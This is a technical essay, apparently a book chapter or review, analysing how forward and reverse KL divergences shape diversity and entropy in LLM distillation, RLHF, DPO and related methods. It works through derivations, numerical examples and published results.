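If reverse KL removes bad tokens quickly and forward KL preserves alternatives, a mixture could do both. Jin and colleagues tried this after finding that a student trained with on-policy reverse KL was uncertain less often than its teacher. Only 6.8% of the student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. Their method uses reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8.

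For students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points over reverse KL alone. Average accuracy rose less, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, as one would expect if the extra variety mainly helps when a student gets several tries. Adding a plain bonus for randomness kept entropy about as high but gave lower accuracy on average, so where the student spread its probability seems to have mattered as well as how much.

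*Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same benefit when it compared methods on instruction following. It scored each student with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the student's wording overlaps with reference answers. The paper's method, AED, uses no forward KL. It splits reverse KL into its teacher-fitting and entropy parts, as above, and reduces the weight on the teacher-fitting part where the teacher is uncertain. AKL is Wu and colleagues' mixture of the two KLs.

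| Teacher → student | Reverse KL | AKL | Entropy-aware (Jin and colleagues) | AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B → 120M | 18.1 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B → TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 24.0 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B → 0.6B | 28.4 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 29.6 |

Each mixture beat plain reverse KL on only one of the three pairs. This result doesn't contradict the gains over eight attempts, because variety does little to raise a score based on overlap with reference answers.

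AED's results are weaker evidence about preserving uncertainty than its description suggests. Its ideal student raises the teacher's probabilities to the power (log V − H)/H, where V is the vocabulary size and H is the teacher's entropy, and rescales them. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an entropy of 1 nat, the power is about 11, which would make the student nearly certain unless the teacher's top tokens were almost tied. Li, Shen and colleagues report that the trained students' entropy generally matched the teacher's better, so training must have stopped well short of that ideal.

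### A teacher judging unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation avoids exposure bias in the student, but it requires the teacher to score text unlike its own. Wang and colleagues call these two problems together "dual exposure bias".

Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that the teacher consistently gave the student's chosen tokens a lower probability than the student did, and concluded that the teacher mostly discourages the student's choices and rarely encourages them. But the average of log(p/π) over the student's own choices is minus the reverse KL, which is negative whenever the two models differ, so even a perfect teacher would produce this pattern on average.

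*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers more convincing evidence from an experiment in which the teacher took over partly written solutions from a weaker student. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer, until its accuracy approached the student's own. Some of the decline may mean only that the solutions had become hard to rescue, but the training results point the same way. Training on the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student very little.

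That paper's method gives later tokens less weight as the disagreement between student and teacher builds up. With a 4-billion-parameter student, it scored 6.9 points higher than standard on-policy distillation on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems after 10 steps but only 1.7 points higher at the end, so its benefit was mainly faster training.

Disagreement also destabilises training when reverse KL is estimated from the sampled token alone. If the student gives a sampled token probability 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.00000001, the reward is −13.8, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues found that clipping extreme rewards raised average accuracy on their three mathematics benchmarks from 46.8% to 47.9%. Replacing those rewards with forward KL over the teacher's top tokens raised it to 49.0%, although the same truncated forward KL had ruined training when used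 on its own.

### Entropy collapse in self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution to the problem. This removes the need for a stronger model. But knowing the solution makes the teacher more certain, and the student learns that certainty. The next teacher is then a copy of the more certain student.

Zucchet and Linderman tested this loop on chemistry questions with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL. An even mixture of the two KL directions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, kept entropy stable when the teacher was a slowly updated average of past students, but not when the teacher was always the latest student, in which case entropy still collapsed.

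The same behaviour appeared in a smaller Qwen3 model on school mathematics, this time with three seeds. In a longer run of this experiment, with one seed per setting, only pure forward KL ended with higher entropy than it started with. Accuracy differed by only a few points between settings as long as entropy didn't collapse, so a developer has some freedom to choose the divergence for its effect on entropy.

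## Preference tuning as matching a reward-weighted target

In distillation, a student learns from a teacher model that can score any text. In RLHF, the reward and the reference model together define an implicit teacher, although there is no actual teacher model. Applying any finding from imitation learning to preference tuning depends on this implicit teacher.

### An expert that exists only as a formula

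For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E over y from π of [ r(x,y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is a whole response and r is its reward. Now define a target distribution that reweights the reference model's responses by their reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

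r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Substituting this into J makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the learner, so maximising J means minimising the reverse KL from the learner to π*. The best possible policy is π* itself. RLHF is therefore reverse KL imitation of an expert defined only by a formula.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The target depends heavily on β:

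| β | Target π* | Average reward under π* | KL(π*‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.54, 0.33, 0.13) | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | (0.002, 0.052, 0.946) | 1.94 | 2.02 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. If r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, π* is the reference model's distribution, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward texts, even if the reward is perfect.

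This interpretation separates choosing a target from matching it, and tuning can fail at either step. The target may be wrong, or the learner may end up far from a good one. The direction of the KL divergence mainly matters for the second failure.

### How this expert differs from a human one

Adversarial imitation needs a discriminator because a human demonstrator supplies samples but no probabilities. By contrast, developers can compute the probability of any text under π*, up to the factor Z, but can't sample from π* directly. RLHF therefore avoids the ratio-estimation problems of GAIL and AIRL but has no demonstrations to copy.

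The learner also starts at the reference model, whereas many imitation learners start from a random policy. With finite rewards, π* gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, so there is initially no strict support mismatch. In practice, the learner may still never sample the responses that are most likely under π*. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 5, while all others have a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, that response has about 99% of the probability under π*, yet the learner would need about a billion samples to produce it once. Training that stops after a few thousand steps can leave the model far from π*.

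The expert π* may also be flawed, because it reflects people's judgements through a learned reward model. Lambert describes this reward signal as a proxy objective at best. If the reward model overestimates a response's reward by δ, the error multiplies that response's odds under π* by exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. Imitating π* more closely can therefore make the language model worse.

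Finally, the simple optimum holds only when the model writes all of the text. For an agent whose tools return random results, the reward-weighted target over whole transcripts gives extra weight to lucky results as well as good actions. The policy can't change how likely each result is once a tool is called, so it can't match this target however long it trains.

### Deriving DPO from the same optimum

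Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for π* to remove the separate reward model. They assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. Substituting the expression for r in terms of π* makes log Z(x) cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. DPO then replaces the unknown π* with the policy it is training. Define the gap

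g = β·log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

The loss for the pair is −log σ(g). In the example with β = 1, people should prefer the response with reward 2 to the one with reward 0 in σ(2), or 88%, of comparisons, so DPO's average loss is lowest at g = 2. The target has this gap because it multiplies the better response's reference probability by 3.43 and the worse one's by 0.46, and the logarithm of the ratio of these factors is 2.

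Each pair's gradient is weighted by β·(1 − σ(g)), so pairs that the policy already orders confidently have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The derivation needs several things to hold before minimising the loss yields π*:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine the reward difference between any two responses that matter. The loss depends only on the gap, so halving the probabilities of both responses leaves it unchanged, and poor coverage leaves much of the policy undetermined.
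- Pairs carry enough labels to reveal how often people prefer each response. With one label per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit.
- The policy can represent π*, and training reaches it.

The standard procedure samples both responses in each preference pair from the reference model. When developers use someone else's dataset and don't have the model that produced it, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

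Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *f-PO* that DPO's derivation assumes the policy is already optimal, which is untrue early in training. This objection is too broad, because every policy is optimal for some reward, namely β·log(π/π_ref), so DPO legitimately fits a reward at every stage. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that a lower DPO loss brings an imperfect policy closer to π* in reverse KL.

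### Three quantities called "the divergence"

Besides the penalty and the distance to the target, papers on preference tuning also use "the divergence" for the loss on recorded data:

| Quantity | Usual form | Averaged over | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | KL(π‖π_ref) | The learner's responses | Moves the target |
| Distance to the target | KL(π‖π*) | The learner's responses | Changes which imperfect match is best |
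| Loss on data | −log σ(g) for DPO | Recorded pairs | Changes how errors on those pairs count |

Evidence about one of these rows doesn't automatically apply to another. The racing driver who steers into the obstacle illustrates a choice of how to measure distance to the target, while methods such as f-DPO change the penalty and therefore the target itself.

### Keeping the target and changing the distance

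The method that Go and colleagues call f-DPG comes closest to repeating the imitation experiments on language models. It fixes the target, p, and minimises any chosen f-divergence to it. The learner writes texts and receives a reward that depends on the ratio p/π, which the method recalculates as the learner changes:

| Divergence | Reward, up to a constant | Reward when p/π = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
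| Forward KL | p/π | 1,000 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 6.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | ½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | 0.5 |

The first three are the rewards that adversarial imitation uses for the same divergences, including AIRL's and GAIL's, but here the ratio comes from a formula instead of a classifier. Reverse KL doesn't require Z, because log Z only adds a constant to the reward. Jensen-Shannon and total variation do require Z, so f-DPG estimates it from the learner's samples.

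Go and colleagues first tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 for sentiment, using the standard RLHF target with β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL to the target, but it did not reduce the other three divergences and left the model with low entropy. Training with any of the other divergences reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall. The methods ranked in the same order in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

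In another test, the model had to include a given word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". Training with forward KL gave the worst result, even as measured by forward KL. The paper suggests that its reward may have been too noisy, which fits the table, where a single text can earn a reward of 1,000. As in adversarial imitation, a divergence can perform poorly because its training signal is poor rather than because its optimum is bad.

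In another experiment, the learner could match the target exactly. Reverse KL still reduced entropy early in training, but the learner later covered the rest of the target. So an early loss of diversity under reverse KL can come from the path training takes, even when the optimum is diverse.

### The divergence hidden in DPO's loss

Han and colleagues apply a similar idea to recorded pairs. Their method, f-PO, treats each label as a distribution that gives probability 1 − ε to the preferred response and a small probability ε to the rejected one. The policy implies probabilities σ(g) and 1 − σ(g) for the same two responses. The loss is an f-divergence between these two distributions.

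Forward KL from the label to the policy gives −log σ(g), the DPO loss, as ε goes to zero. (Han and colleagues put the learner first in the divergence, so they call this direction reverse KL.) Reverse KL gives EXO, another published method. DPO's derivation starts from a reverse KL objective over whole responses, but its loss is a forward KL over the choice between two responses. Calling DPO "mode seeking" because RLHF minimises reverse KL confuses these two objectives.

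Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with the SFT model that tuning started from. On dialogue, DPO won 58.0% of comparisons, EXO 73.0% and the best f-PO variant 80.5%. That variant used an α-divergence, a family that interpolates between forward and reverse KL, with α set close to the reverse KL end. But Han and colleagues tuned α, and took the DPO and EXO results from an earlier paper.

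The choice of divergence mattered less in newer models. Across four setups with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark averaged 25.1%. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log probability over response length, averaged 30.1%. Adding a tuned α-divergence to SimPO raised this to 31.4%, so most of the gain over DPO came from SimPO's changes, not the divergence.

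### How quickly probability moves

In early 2024, developers disagreed about whether preference tuning needed reinforcement learning or whether DPO, or even SFT on the preferred responses, was enough. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared these methods by how recently the current policy had generated the training text and by whether the loss had a "negative gradient", which pushes down the probability of bad responses.

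In one task, the shortest possible responses earned the highest reward, but the reference model rarely produced them. Fresher samples sped up learning with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO did far better than SFT on preferred responses. In another task, responses of average length earned the highest reward, and all the methods did about equally well. On-policy DPO, which combines fresh samples with a negative gradient, did best when the reference model was far from the best responses. Fresh samples and negative gradients also improved results in tests with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral 7B.

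Tajwar and colleagues use "mode seeking" to describe both training on fresh samples and using negative gradients. They prove that SFT on reward-weighted samples from the reference model minimises a forward KL, while on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a regularised reverse KL. Contrastive losses such as DPO don't minimise reverse KL, but they can behave similarly by moving probability from rejected responses mainly to those that are already likely. The researchers tested the effect of fresh samples by changing the samples under a fixed loss. For negative gradients, they changed the loss and kept the data offline.

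Their explanation concerns speed, and applies even to a learner that can match the target. Suppose two responses currently have equal probability a, and the target gives them q₁ and q₂. If the logits can move freely, one step with learning rate η changes their log-odds by

forward KL: η·(q₁ − q₂)

reverse KL: η·a·log(q₁/q₂)

With q₁ = 0.6, q₂ = 0.01 and a = 0.3, the changes are 0.59η for forward KL and 1.23η for reverse KL. Reverse KL is slow for rare responses because its change is multiplied by a, as it was for the inherited errors in distillation. Fresh sampling can help the model reach rare responses in stages, since a model that has learned to write somewhat shorter responses will sample still shorter ones more often.

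A negative gradient doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. In the Pythia model, DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, so other responses became more likely. DPO raised the probability of preferred responses in Mistral 7B, which was trained on pairs whose responses differed more.

### When the code changes the penalty

The KL penalty is a sum over far too many responses to compute, so training code estimates it from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimators, K1 and K3. If ρ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the learner's, K1 is −log ρ and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. K3 usually varies less between samples. Both average to the correct penalty, but their gradients depend on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward as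 a fixed number or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct: KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus a forward KL gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Per-token KL(π_ref‖π) on the learner's text | Stable |

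Using K1 in the loss has no effect on average because the learner's probabilities must always add up to 1. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, made it common to use K3 in the loss. Using K3 this way gives the gradient of a forward KL, so π* is no longer the optimum, though a developer may still report the penalty as a reverse KL.

On mathematics training with β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both models tested. The relative gain averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on unfamiliar science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shah and colleagues don't know why. Entropy was lower with K1 in the reward, so greater diversity doesn't explain its advantage.

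Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without it worked best. This is evidence against the argument by Korbak and colleagues that matching a target accounts for RLHF's success, at least when a program can check the answers. Without a penalty there is no reward-weighted target, and any policy that always answers correctly is optimal. Which of these policies the model learns depends on where it started and how it was trained.

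## Mode seeking and the loss of diversity after tuning

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning than before it, a loss that Kirk and colleagues measured in 2023. A popular explanation comes straight from imitation learning:

1. Reverse KL drops modes.
2. Preference tuning uses reverse KL.
3. So tuned models lose diversity, and forward KL would restore it.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used this reasoning to propose alternatives to DPO's usual penalty, and newer papers still use it.

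The first premise holds when a learner can't match its target or stops training early, and Go and colleagues' low-entropy models give it some support. The second is true of the usual penalty, but replacing that penalty changes the target, so it isn't equivalent to changing the divergence in imitation learning. The conclusion also assumes that the target is diverse, so that only an imperfect match could lose variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the target often isn't diverse.

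### A target that is already concentrated

Take two responses to the same prompt and compare their probabilities under the target π*. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's odds. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. Two correct answers with reference probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 therefore stay at 9 to 1 for every β. Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference, but it never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

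If two responses have equal reference probabilities, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other under the optimal policy. When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times. A learned reward model can score two equally good essays 0.1 apart, and at that setting the optimal policy would virtually always write the higher-scoring one.

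When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response wins. Suppose the rarer of the two answers above earns 0.1 more than the common one:

| β | Odds of the rarer answer against the common one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.046 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2,400 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴² to 1 |

The target contains a real mixture only in a narrow range around β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a toy problem with 100 tokens. From the rewards and reference probabilities of two good regions, they used the formula to calculate that the policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132. The trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

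A perfect optimiser with unlimited data would therefore collapse too, but "collapse" covers two different outcomes here. Tuning with unequal rewards destroys variety that the reference model had. With equal rewards, the target keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers but adds none. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as failures because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability.

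### What a forward KL penalty changes

Now replace the penalty with β·KL(π_ref‖π). Leaving out terms the learner can't affect, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) + β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so the derivative must be the same number Λ for every response:

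r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

Λ is larger than the highest reward, and exactly one value makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward.)

The exponential has gone, so this target is less extreme. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1, the odds in favour of the better one are:

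| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

At β = 0.001, the forward penalty still puts 99.5% of the probability on one response. With equal rewards, Λ − r(y) is the same for both responses, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, as under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of KL matters less for coverage than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Their conclusion holds for equal rewards and for very small β, but the middle row shows a range where the type of penalty matters a good deal.

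A forward KL penalty also doesn't turn training into forward KL imitation. If it did, there would be some fixed target h such that raising the objective always meant lowering KL(h‖π). The derivative of −KL(h‖π) with respect to π(y) is h(y)/π(y). Matching it to the derivative above, up to a scaling factor and a constant c, requires h(y) to be proportional to

β·π_ref(y) + π(y)·( r(y) − c )

This contains π unless every response has the same reward, so h would have to change whenever the learner changed. The intuition that forward KL covers all of a target's modes applies to a fixed target, and there is no fixed target here.

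The true gradient of KL(π*‖π) is the SFT gradient on samples from π*, but nobody can sample from π* directly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on its own answers, filtered for high reward, comes closer to forward KL than the forward penalty does.

### Forward KL in preference pairs

Wang and colleagues had already built forward KL and other penalties into DPO in 2023. Their method, f-DPO, starts from the objective E[r] − β·D_f, where D_f averages f(u) over the reference model's responses and u is π/π_ref. For each response, the best policy satisfies

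r(y) = β·f′(u) + λ − α(y)

Here λ enforces that probabilities add up to 1, and α(y) enforces that none is negative. λ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. α(y) differs between responses and would not cancel, but it can be nonzero only where π(y) is zero. If f′ isn't defined at zero, the best policy never gives a response zero probability, so α(y) vanishes everywhere. The loss for a pair is then

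−log σ( β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, which gives the same target as the derivation in the previous subsection. Jensen-Shannon also qualifies, but total variation and chi-squared don't, because their derivatives exist at zero.

Wang and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs the model orders correctly, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique. The α-divergence is reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1.

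| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL's accuracy of 54.3% is barely better than chance, so the model tuned with it may be more varied mainly because tuning changed it less, even though the trade-off looks like mode seeking. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 requires DPO to multiply the odds between the two responses by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Forward KL can produce the same gap by cutting the rejected response to about a twentieth of its reference probability and leaving the preferred one unchanged. A fair comparison of penalties would adjust β until each model reached the same accuracy. Jensen-Shannon comes closest to a matched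 comparison, and it gained very little diversity.

### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards of good responses so that the target gives them all the same probability. In each batch, it picks an anchor z, the response most likely under the reference model among those whose reward is at least a threshold τ. Every response y above the threshold then receives

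r̄(y) = r(z) + β·( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Substituting this into the target formula cancels π_ref(y). For the two correct answers, whose reference probabilities are in a 9 to 1 ratio, setting β = 0.1 leaves the common answer's reward at 1 and raises the rarer one's to 1 + 0.1·log 9 = 1.22. At β = 0.001, the rarer answer gets only 1.002. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

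In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under ordinary training with a range of β values, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format. MARA worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

The gains were smaller on open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one learned reward model and evaluated it with another. RLOO, a standard algorithm, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

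| Model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. Ordinary tuning therefore did not measurably reduce the number of distinct answers, although a measure of variety based on meaning did fall. Only the forward version of MARA differs clearly from the rest, which is some evidence that forward KL helps once the target is diverse.

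MARA also helped a model that proposes drug molecules find more unique high-reward candidates, with gains of 4% to 12%, but measures of broader structural variety didn't improve consistently. This fits MARA's design, which equalises the probability of individual responses, so a solution with a thousand acceptable phrasings still gets a thousand times the probability of a solution with one.

The method also removes a safeguard. The bonus is largest for the high-reward responses that are least likely under the reference model, and these can include nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the penalty, because removing it can let models exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

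### Collapse on the way to the target

The target formula doesn't fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the reference model. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimal policy, which never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers.

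Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that needs no KL term. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ its reward minus the current average reward. If the logits can move freely and training takes very small steps up the gradient of expected reward, then

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

When two outcomes earn equal rewards, the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. Suppose a model starts with two correct answers, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, and one wrong answer with probability 0.90. Under the equation, the odds between the correct answers grow from 9 to 1 to about 25 to 1 when half of the responses are correct. They reach 73 to 1 at 90% correct and 240 to 1 at 99%.

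Every mixture of the two correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour collapse onto one of them. The drift towards one answer comes from following the objective's gradient in the logits. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they blame the objective itself.

They also say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but a KL penalty pulls the odds back to 9 to 1. This pull is very weak when β is small. Among correct answers, odds of 240 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 add 0.09 nats of reverse KL, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.00009 against a reward of 1. So the model can stay collapsed for a long time during training even if the optimum isn't collapsed.

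Inverse probability scaling counters the loss of diversity by dividing each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appeared in the current group of samples, with a limit to keep rare outcomes from dominating. If nine of ten samples give one correct answer and the tenth gives another, their rewards become 1.1 and 10. The stable policy produces outcomes in proportion to their original reward.

On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, this method recovered a larger share of the solutions than ordinary GRPO. The share rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in a task on Boolean programs. The causal inference result ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit.

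Their drug-design results are harder to trust. On one task that both groups used, the baseline algorithm found 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, but had not found 100 after 5,000 in Sinha and colleagues' runs.

Producing outcomes in proportion to their reward can also be the wrong goal. If two good outcomes have a reward of 1 each and a hundred poor ones have a reward of 0.1 each, a proportional policy will produce poor outcomes 83% of the time. The method also has to recognise when two outcomes are the same, which is easy for numbers but difficult for essays.

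*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blames reverse KL, arguing that its mode-seeking behaviour makes GRPO reinforce the first high-reward solution it finds. Sinha and colleagues' equation produces this rich-get-richer pattern without any KL, so the pattern isn't evidence for the mode-seeking explanation. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes DMPO, which builds a target over each group of sampled responses in proportion to their rewards, then approximates forward KL to that target. This changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. DMPO's target gives two sampled correct answers equal weight, even if the reference model gave them very different probabilities, so an increase in diversity may come from the target rather than from forward KL.

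### Forward KL or rehearsal

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for changing the divergence. It addresses a common pattern in training on checkable answers, in which pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) rises while pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) stagnates or falls.

Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, first has the original model answer every training prompt eight times. For Llama models, prompts with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. The model trains on the remaining prompts by reinforcement learning with no penalty. On the near-perfect prompts it gets no reward, and the only loss is a divergence from the original model, computed on a stored correct answer. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier correct answers, and Li and colleagues describe it as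 a form of experience replay.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested on Bird, on Spider, another query dataset, and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts each. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Source of the penalty's samples | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
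|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | – | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | Learner | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | Original model | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Forward KL | Original model | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Original model | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

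On Bird, the reverse KL penalty did as well as forward KL over 16 attempts, and better than no penalty. This result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity. Forward KL's advantage appeared on tasks outside the training data, where the model kept all of its mathematics ability with forward KL but lost 12 points with reverse KL.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. Llama's average over several attempts fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL but only to 54.4 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.4 with forward KL.

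In a separate test, Li and colleagues looked directly for dropped modes by building a model that wrote queries in five styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most of its outputs were in one style, whereas forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

But the reverse KL and forward KL runs differ in more than direction. The forward KL runs train on the original model's answers instead of the learner's, keep only correct ones, and apply the loss only to prompts the model had nearly mastered. Any of these differences could protect old skills.

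The run with α = 0.2 is the closest to a control, because its divergence is close to reverse KL but it uses the same stored answers as the forward version. On mathematics, it recovered 9.5 points of the 12.5-point gap between reverse and forward KL, so most of that gap probably comes from the rehearsal data. On Spider, it recovered none of the gap over 16 attempts, and scores rose steadily as α moved towards forward KL.

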